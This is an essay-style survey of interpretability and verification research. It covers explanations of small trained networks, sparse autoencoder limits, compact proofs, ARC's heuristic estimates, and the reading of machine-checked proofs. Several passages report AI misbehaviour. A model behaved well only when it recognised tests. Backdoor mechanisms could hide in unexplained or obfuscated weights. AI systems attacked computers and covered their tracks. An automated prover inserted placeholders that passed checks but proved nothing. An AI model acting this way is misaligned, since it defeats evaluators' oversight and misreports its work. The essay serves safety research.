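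Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a different method for the same kind of sum. A clock face shows how the second method works. Both 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 make 6, and the halfway points of both pairs lie on the line through the centre of the clock and the 3. A network can therefore find the sum from the line that the halfway point is on. This fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 12 and 6, because their halfway point is the centre, so the network needs other circles to handle these pairs. Some of the networks ran several methods in parallel.

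The first explanation may well be right about the network it described, but it didn't show how networks in general learn this task. Earlier accounts also treated a calculation in the middle layer of networks that use the halfway-point method as a black box. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked out this calculation, in which each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve.

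Researchers revised their explanations more thoroughly for a related task, combining shuffles. Doing one shuffle of five cards after another has the same effect as a single third shuffle, which the network has to identify. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks as converting each shuffle into a table of numbers and multiplying the tables. The next year Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed instead that the networks sort shuffles into families. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found structure that both had missed. They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every pair. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

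Both earlier explanations contained real insights and passed their authors' own tests, but they left out enough that nobody could use them to deduce that the networks were any good at the task.

### From 10 weights to 432

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of much smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it.

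One group of researchers requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of its accuracy, reached by reasoning about the weights without running the network on examples. A description of the parts does not meet this standard. The table shows how far the researchers got with three networks from a family whose task is to read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

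| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 10 | 99.99% | full |
| 3 numbers | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 10 numbers | 432 | 95.3% | partial, with a clear role for 5 of 16 neurons |

To find the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one, the 10-weight network gives each position a score and chooses the position with the higher score. If the numbers are *x* and *y*, the difference between the scores is *ax* − *by*, where the multipliers *a* and *b* are positive but vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the network is right because the correct multiplier is larger. In the other two, *a* and *b* should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This makes the network wrong on a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that the researchers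 measured.

To judge whether this is a full understanding, ARC adds up how surprising each step is. A fact that could equally have gone either way, such as whether a weight is positive or negative, adds one bit. The argument needs 14 such checks on the weights and four on the multipliers. Finding that two multipliers match to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, and this happens twice, which brings the total to about 40 bits. An explanation is full if its total surprise, including anything it leaves unexplained, is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this condition.

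Their rule penalises explaining a network by listing cases. Listing six regions is fine, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and for a much deeper network the surprises in the list would far outnumber the bits in the weights. For the 32-weight network, the researchers therefore used approximate symmetries, which let them handle several cases at once.

Neither approach was enough for the 432-weight network, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Roughly, one neuron stores the largest number that came before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of these leave one earlier number out of that maximum. Comparing the maximum with and without a number shows whether that number was the largest, which helps find the second-largest number.

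The researchers extended this idea to design a network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, better than the trained one. But their design uses 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of them. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the small errors in each description matter more as the neurons get more complicated. A reader who later worked on the same network reported that disabling almost any neuron cut its accuracy dramatically, so an explanation could safely ignore very little.

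The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The network with 432 weights is harder to explain than the one with 227,000, partly because the explanation of the larger network did not have to meet ARC's test. The tasks also differ. Addition around a circle has an elegant mathematical structure and few possible inputs, and the larger network gets essentially all of them right. The 432-weight network is wrong on about one list in 21, and an explanation of its accuracy has to account for the failures too.

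ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. The argument is convincing if "fully" is meant in ARC's sense, but it matters less to researchers who would accept a coarser explanation. A large model may also do these tasks in a way that is easier to understand than the method of a network limited to 16 neurons.

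### What explanations of large models leave out

The figures available for large models measure much weaker kinds of completeness. One test replaces a model's activations at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

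Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as the loss falls. An autoencoder could miss half or even nine tenths of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The table of word sequences looked good for the same reason. Neel Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point, but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power, so the estimate is rough.

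The estimate is also more than two years old, but in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, still described the reconstruction error as significant, with no sign of going away. Researchers continue to work on the tool, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new "turn-averaged" version from June.

Coverage can also mean the share of cases where a method gives researchers useful insight. The experiment on Dallas and Austin used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each influences the others and the output. Anthropic reported that these graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. Even in those examples, the researchers thought they had captured only a small fraction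 of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is a respectable success rate for a new method, but it doesn't mean that researchers have explained a quarter of the model, since each graph covers one prompt and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

More recent work on neurons reports higher numbers, but most of them are averages over ordinary text, like the small rise in loss when Tigges and colleagues silenced a model's weakest activations. Such an average can hide rare behaviour almost completely. Suppose an explanation is completely wrong about one token in a million, and each error adds 20 bits of loss. The average loss rises by 0.00002 bits, too little to notice, even if the model begins deleting a company's files at that token.

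In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) raises a related concern. The critic praises the work on neurons but notes that researchers originally said they studied a model's mechanisms to explain, and perhaps anticipate, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Results on a sample of typical prompts don't show how well the same descriptions would work in those situations.

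### Networks built to be explained

Researchers can train a model that is easier to explain instead of trying to explain an existing one. The best-known recent attempt is the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which contain the quotation-mark circuit. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of the OpenAI team, compares their circuits with a famous one found in an ordinary language model in 2022. The 2022 circuit works out which of two people a sentence should name next. It contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the researchers who found it didn't try to explain the other main type of component. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

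According to the essay, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier team explained an existing model and the OpenAI team trained a new one to be simple. However, the test of the sparse circuits was slightly stricter. Both teams replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but the earlier team averaged over sentences from the same narrow task, which preserves a good deal of information about the task. The OpenAI team averaged over all of the training data.

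Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They also found that making a model sparser reduces its ability at a given size, and that using a larger model can recover some of the loss. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that methods of this kind will become efficient enough for leading models.

Even the sparse models are far from completely explained. According to the essay, neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. The essay also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. The author finds the hard tests encouraging because they let the field measure its progress, and hopes that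 a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-1 could come next. GPT-1 was already very old by 2025 standards, but the author hopes such a model would contain patterns that recur in larger ones.

Researchers could also build a sparse model that imitates an existing one on a narrow range of inputs, then study the copy. How much they learned about the original would depend on whether the copy had the same internal steps or only the same outputs.

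### Several explanations of the same network

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Maxime Méloux, François Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One task was "exclusive or", where the output is yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes.

There are several ways for a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is yes. It could check that at least one input is yes and that they aren't both yes. Or it could separately detect "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both methods always give the same outputs, but only the first has a part that detects when both inputs are yes.

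Méloux and colleagues tried the field's two main strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In a single trained network, this produced 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as logical steps in more than 500 ways on average. The second is to start with a candidate method and look for it among the network's activations. This also found several incompatible methods in the same network, and the same method seemed to be present in several places.

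The result is most worrying for anyone who takes a successful test as proof that they have found *the* mechanism. But it depends on how strict the tests are, and stricter ones could eliminate many of the rival explanations. In the example above, researchers could look for a neuron that is active only when both inputs are yes, and see what happens when they disable it. Some rivals may also be the same explanation in different words, just as "not both" means the same as "at least one is missing". Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If two explanations make the same predictions about every input and every intervention, a person who wants to predict or control the network can use either. The choice may matter for new cases, however, if the explanations agree only on the cases tested so far.

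Whether different networks learn the same method is a separate question. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. They found that networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. Each network might still have a single correct explanation, but a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the old explanation still applies, even if the new model does just as well on every benchmark.

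### Whether researchers should still aim for everything

By 2025 these difficulties had led to an open dispute about what the field should try to do. That April, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The next month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption that people can understand a system as complex as a neural network by working upwards from its smallest parts. They preferred that researchers look for higher-level patterns in a model's activations.

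The claim that the field had provided no insight was too strong even when it was made, since Anthropic had published the Dallas experiment two months earlier. The doubt about working up from small parts is harder to dismiss, because researchers who understood several parts of the 432-weight network well still could not explain why the whole network was 95% accurate.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had done much of the work that Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticising, and by the end of the year it had largely given up on complete reverse engineering. Besides the reconstruction error, the team cites self-repair, where a model compensates for a lost component by using others, so removing a component gives a misleading picture of what it did. Models also increasingly act over many steps and use outside tools, so the process to be explained is much longer. The team doesn't rule out that complete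 reverse engineering could work with more time, but regards it as one bet among several. It wants researchers to judge every approach by whether it helps with a concrete task.

The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers at Anthropic compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than the pair of prompts. The team acknowledges that, in this kind of work generally, it is hard to show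 that such a change comes from the model no longer recognising the test rather than from a side effect of interfering with its activations.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published soon afterwards, defends the original goal. It compares partial methods to fixing a program by inserting "print" statements, which reveal a few facts at a time and can give a confusing picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. The author also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if future models are very different from today's.

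One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what full understanding would mean. He argued that to answer any question about a model, a person would need to know everything the model has learned about a very detailed world. Unlimited time to look up details for each question wouldn't solve this, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. If the aim is only a more reliable answer than other methods give, he saw little reason to call the work ambitious. This is a good objection to the slogan of ambitious interpretability, but he liked most of the research and thought it more likely than other approaches to work on future systems very different from today's.

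Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote the goal of complete understanding, has also moved away from it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that the team historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up what they had done in a series of incidents, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. These reasons mostly concern urgency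 and would apply even if a complete explanation were possible in twenty years.

The original goal still has supporters. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the survey of open problems, among the people pursuing it. Cammarata describes his improved version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and thinks researchers can now study large models directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Cammarata's company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. ARC has kept the ambition but no longer requires that people understand the result. It wants an algorithm that uses all the structure in a model to estimate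 whatever someone wants to know, and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for this.

### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind. Someone who wants to change a behaviour they have already observed needs to find something that controls it, and can then test for side effects. Someone investigating an incident needs to explain one run of the model. Both start from a particular event, and most of the network may have nothing to do with it.

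Researchers who want to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism don't know where in the model to look. If they explained 99% of a model with a trillion weights and found nothing wrong, the remaining 10 billion weights could still contain a mechanism that responds to a trigger phrase. The percentage would be reassuring only if they had some reason to think that a dangerous mechanism was as likely to be in the part they had explained as in the rest. A mechanism hidden by training or planted by an attacker would probably be in the part that is hardest to interpret.

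To rule out a behaviour, an explanation therefore has to cover every input and can't ignore any component, but it doesn't need to reproduce the model's outputs exactly or say what each component is for. For the parts it leaves unexplained, it only has to show that their effect is too small to produce the behaviour. In the loan model at the start of this section, the stray weights could change a score by at most 0.001 and no applicant was that close to the threshold, so nobody had to know what the weights were doing.

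Limits on how much a small disturbance can grow are hard to establish for deep networks. If each layer could at most double a disturbance, a disturbance of 0.001 could grow to more than a million after 30 layers. Real disturbances usually grow far less, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case unless researchers can show why it never happens. Showing that requires understanding more of the network, so people who want to rule things out keep returning to the search for a full explanation.

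A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wondered whether many small explanations, each valid for one type of input, might together cover all the relevant inputs, even if no single explanation could. This could work well for a model with a limited job, such as reading invoices. For a general chatbot, someone would have to show that the explanations left no gaps, and a malicious user would look for an input that none of them covered. If developers could reliably identify such inputs, they could have the chatbot refuse them, which would make it safer but less useful.

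## Whether an answer must be understood to be useful

Even if nobody can explain a model completely, people might still get reliable answers about it from tests, proof-checking programs or algorithms that read its weights. According to premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, an answer is useless to people who can't follow it. But people can understand what an answer means without being able to follow its justification. A woman who takes a pregnancy test knows what "pregnant" means and has good reason to trust the test, though she probably can't explain the chemistry that coloured the strip. An answer is clearly useless to someone who doesn't know what it means, but one whose justification they can't follow may still be useful, depending on what they want to do with it.

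### What people want an answer for

Prediction requires the least understanding. Biologists use the protein shapes AlphaFold 2 predicts without following its computation. A shop can estimate how often its chatbot misquotes prices by counting the errors in a sample of its answers.

An engineer can often correct a fault by trial and error, without understanding its cause. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. A developer can likewise retrain a model that gives dangerous advice without knowing why it did so. But the new training may have removed the tendency or may only have taught the model when to hide it, and the developer's tests might not show which.

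Someone who certifies a model vouches for it to people who will rely on it. The certifier has to know exactly what they are claiming and how often such certificates turn out to be wrong. They don't have to follow every step behind the claim, just as a bridge inspector doesn't have to check the arithmetic inside the stress-analysis software.

Holding someone responsible for a model's output sometimes requires an explanation of the model, but not always. In many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody works out how the defect arose, so compensation doesn't require such an explanation. Blame often requires only an explanation of what people did. If a hospital tested a model only on adults and then used it on children, an investigator can blame the hospital without knowing what happened inside the network. But someone who has been refused a loan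 may want to contest the reasons, and can't if the lender has none to give. Park thinks no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands. That seems right about a judge's ruling, though juries in Britain and the United States usually give no reasons, and people accept their verdicts partly because they understand the procedure.

Learning is the one use of an answer that requires understanding it almost by definition. A grandmaster who copies AlphaZero's move without understanding why it works may win the game, but hasn't learned the idea behind it.

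### Processes too long to inspect

Philosophers of science encountered this problem in computer simulations before neural networks made it common. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. Large language models and weather simulations with trillions of steps are both essentially opaque to every human.

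Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, separate two obstacles: the steps may go by too fast for anyone to follow, and even a person with a full record of them might not have time to check them. How much a person can check also depends on what they already know. Someone who understands a computer's basic circuits can justify every step by which it prints "hello world", because each familiar circuit counts as a single step, but the same person would run out of time with a much longer program.

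Julian Newman objected that opacity is only a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-designed programs consist of modules that people can check and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides details that a programmer doesn't need. In any case, Newman's remedy is mostly unavailable for a trained model, because nobody designed its internal modules, if it has any.

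If people could justify a result only by checking every step, they would not be justified in believing much of modern science. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

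Goldman did not require the coffee drinker to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require something like this of scientists, who should be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they used to check a simulation. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. They list four sources of trust:

- verification, which compares a program with the mathematical model it is supposed to carry out, and validation, which compares its results with the world
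- robustness, meaning that models built in different ways give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

These sources don't all apply to trained models. In a weather simulation, engineers can verify that the program solves the equations of air flow. For a neural network, they can verify that the computer multiplies the weights correctly, but there is usually no separate theory of what the weights ought to compute. Robustness is also less reassuring, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods and may well share their mistakes. Trust in a trained model therefore depends mostly on validation and its track record.

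### A record made under other conditions

Reliabilism supports trusting a model only in cases similar to those where it has been reliable. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. But it can be hard to know which situations are similar. The image models that recognised fish by the fishermen's fingers might have had an excellent record on anglers' photographs, but that record wouldn't have shown that they could recognise fish in the sea. Someone who didn't know about the fingers could have thought the two sets of pictures were similar because both showed fish.

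A person who knew about the fingers could have predicted where the record would stop applying. This is a strong reason to want some understanding even when prediction is the only goal. That understanding can be very partial, since knowing about the fingers explains almost nothing else about the model.

The problem is worse when models can recognise tests. AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, points out that a sufficiently capable AI system is unlikely to be fooled by "honey-pots", the artificial temptations that testers use to see whether it will misbehave. If a model has behaved well in ten million tests but recognised all of them as tests, its record contains no examples of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. AlphaFold 2 is a much easier case, because biologists can keep testing its predictions by measuring new proteins, and there is no apparent reason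 why those predictions would be more accurate when they are being checked.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 very small transformers. Each network reads a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

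The team first worked out how the networks do this. A single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, the 21 gets about 77% of their combined weight. The network then copies what it has attended to into its output.

Because the head takes a weighted average, a network that is right about certain simplified lists must also be right about the original one. For the list 7, 30, 12, 5, a proof only has to consider lists that keep the largest number and the last one and use at most one other number, such as 7, 30, 7, 5. A shorter proof also uses the finding that a number's weight rises steadily with its size, and it groups numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. The table gives the average results, with computation rounded to the nearest power of two.

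| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first reduction cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next cuts computation only 16-fold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

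A proof's guarantee gets weaker when the interpretation leaves more out, because the proof has to assume that whatever is missing does as much damage as possible. Proofs of the same type gave a better guarantee when a network's attention fitted the simple "larger gets more" pattern more closely. *Compact proofs* can therefore be used to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes, and Wilson Wu and colleagues did this for the networks that combine shuffles.

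Small errors can also compound. A network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of numbers. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, some true and important claims about large networks may have no compact proof, however well people understand the main mechanism.

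These proofs are nevertheless a counterexample to premise 3 in its simplest form. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one network, which is millions of operations long and which nobody needs to read. Someone who understands the theorem knows why the resulting figure can be trusted, even if they have no idea why it is 95% instead of 60%.

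### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to succeed on large networks. Its 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way a network's parts could interact, including accidental interactions that make no difference. Proving that a pattern is absent is also very hard. For example, mathematicians at the time expected that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but nobody could prove it.

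ARC therefore proposed what it calls heuristic explanations. In this approach, one starts with an estimate that presumes no pattern, and revises it when someone points one out. For the zeros in pi, the starting estimate is that one digit in ten is zero. Such an estimate can be wrong, but making it doesn't require assuming the worst about everything unexplained. For the networks that find the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did.

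ARC scores these explanations in bits of surprise, as it did for the 10-weight network. The post's example is a small logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, each "true" would carry one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

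Someone might first notice that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" unless both halves are false. If the halves were random, the gate would output "true" three times in four, so each "true" now counts for only 0.415 bits. The observation adds one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The total falls to about 107 bits.

Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. With the NOT gates placed as they are, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top. One of the two must be true, so the final OR never outputs "false". This explanation leaves nothing surprising about the outputs and takes 23 bits: one for the final gate, 15 for the pattern of NOTs and 7 for the matching pairs of ANDs and ORs.

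Anyone can follow that explanation, which is also a proof. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a real network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. People would give it to an algorithm instead of reading it.

Suppose a program labels a network's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Measuring that chance by running the network would take about 10<sup>18</sup> trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the three rates. An obvious way to cheat is to write the final answer into the explanation. ARC's formal version prevents this by requiring good estimates, on average, for a large family of questions chosen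 at random.

The Alignment Research Center's latest results, from May 2026, concern its layer-by-layer method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes came within 30% of the right probability for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation. In practice, it often took longer than sampling because the researchers had not seriously tried to make it fast on real hardware.

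*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind these results, suggests that further work could make training much more efficient where rare events account for most of the loss. But the results are for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that just matching sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger trained networks in its AlgZoo collection, including the one with 432 weights. ARC has since opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Christiano, who now heads ARC, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

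If ARC succeeded, people would receive a number, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, from an explanation that none of them could read. They would still want a reason to trust the algorithm. Because its estimates are not proofs, that trust would have to rest partly on its record, but nobody can check an estimate against the true rate of an event too rare to observe. Researchers could plant failures of known frequency in test networks and see whether the algorithm found them. That would be useful evidence, though planted failures may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

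Something deliberately hidden would be even harder to detect. ARC acknowledges that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. This could also apply to a network's weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. That might work for a developer, but an outside inspector who received only the finished weights would have no such record.

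### What mathematicians still have to read

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about whether to accept proofs that nobody can read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check them, which took over 1,000 hours.

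The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". Before, a person could in principle check every step, but now mathematicians relied partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as they would in an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because a genius called Simon was so often right. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, though people had much better evidence that computers were reliable.

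One reply is that people don't have to accept the computer's result on authority. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in which a proof assistant, a program that accepts only logical steps that follow fixed rules, verified everything, including the long computation. The core program that applies those rules is small enough for experts to examine. They still have to trust the hardware, but they can run the check on several different machines.

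By 2026, AI systems were writing such proofs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter how one system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The conjecture concerns the limits of what quantum computers can speed up. The proof assistant Lean accepted the proof, and after the system improved the result twice, Lean accepted the final version. Lean's check settles whether the theorem is true, but as Clark remarks, people then have to understand the results.

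People who use a theorem must at least understand what it states. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, though Beisbart notes that disputes about the discovery continue. Live Science reported that the proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who heard only that "the equations can break down" might wrongly conclude that the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force.

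People also need to know what a checked proof assumes. Park describes two attempts to check another AI result, OpenAI's disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One automated system filled the gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the program's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a formal version by assuming the two deepest results it needed without proving them. Mathematicians had long accepted those results, so the second attempt was still informative, but only to readers who looked at the list of assumptions.

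The Erdős result also needed another kind of human work. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language. According to Park, other mathematicians could understand the machine's proof only after these experts had discussed, simplified and improved it. The conjecture was false regardless of this work, but the work let other mathematicians use the ideas in their own research.

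STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for its 2027 meeting to have a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The rule makes sense even for a theorem that Lean has checked, because people attend a conference to learn from one another, and an author who can't explain a result has little to teach them.

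Mathematical practice suggests a more defensible version of premise 3, in which people need to understand what an answer claims, what it assumes and why its method deserves trust, but not every step in between. This requirement is far easier to meet than the original, although for the most important claims about models, even understanding what is being claimed is difficult.

### Stating that a model is safe

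The claim "the network outputs the largest of four numbers at least 95% of the time" is exact, because "largest" has a mathematical definition and the 95% refers to a definite set of lists. Gross and colleagues say their approach can handle any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but the claim "this model is safe" doesn't have one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a possible catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that carefully investigate whether an output is suspicious. The exact claim would be something like "on inputs drawn from this distribution, the detector flags the output less than once in a billion times". A person can understand that claim, and an algorithm might one day establish that it is true. But the claim is only about what the detector flags, so it would remain true even if a model cleverer than the detector produced catastrophic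 outputs that the detector passed.

The distribution of inputs is another weak point. Nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask a chatbot next year. ARC accepts that developers must learn this from samples, because nature hasn't been shaped to fool people, as a trained model may have been. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers choose their inputs to cause trouble.

The deepest difficulty is defining a good outcome. The researcher who wrote ARC's 2026 account of its work concedes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and calls this problem the most neglected part of the agenda. He would like an AI system to make the world better according to its user's eventual judgement. He considers it a real technical problem to distinguish improving the world from influencing the user to judge it favourably. A flawless proof could still certify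 a manipulative model if it used the wrong definition of a good outcome.

Park wants AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their most important claims in a form that a machine can check. He grants that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. His proposal would help most with narrow claims. Engineers can prove that ordinary software has certain properties, so they might be able to prove that an agent's messages all pass through a particular filter, whatever the agent's weights are. People would still have to judge whether the filter stops the right messages, and they would have to understand the claim well enough to see that the proof hadn't settled this.

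### Science without understanding

Some scientists think a correct answer is not enough. In a 2022 article on AI and scientific understanding, the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They agree that it would revolutionise science and technology, but they think it would not fully satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it made its predictions because understanding is one of the main aims of science.

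Krenn and colleagues take their idea of understanding partly from the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its typical consequences without calculating them exactly. Someone who understands why gases exert pressure knows at once that a sealed can may burst if heated, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. A person with only the oracle would have to ask it about the can, and then ask again about a balloon.

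The complaint gives only limited support to premise 3. Krenn and colleagues expect the oracle to be enormously useful, so an answer can miss one of the aims of physics and still cure a disease. It would also be odd for physicists to refuse a correct prediction about a fusion reactor because they didn't yet understand it, since they could build the reactor while they studied the prediction.

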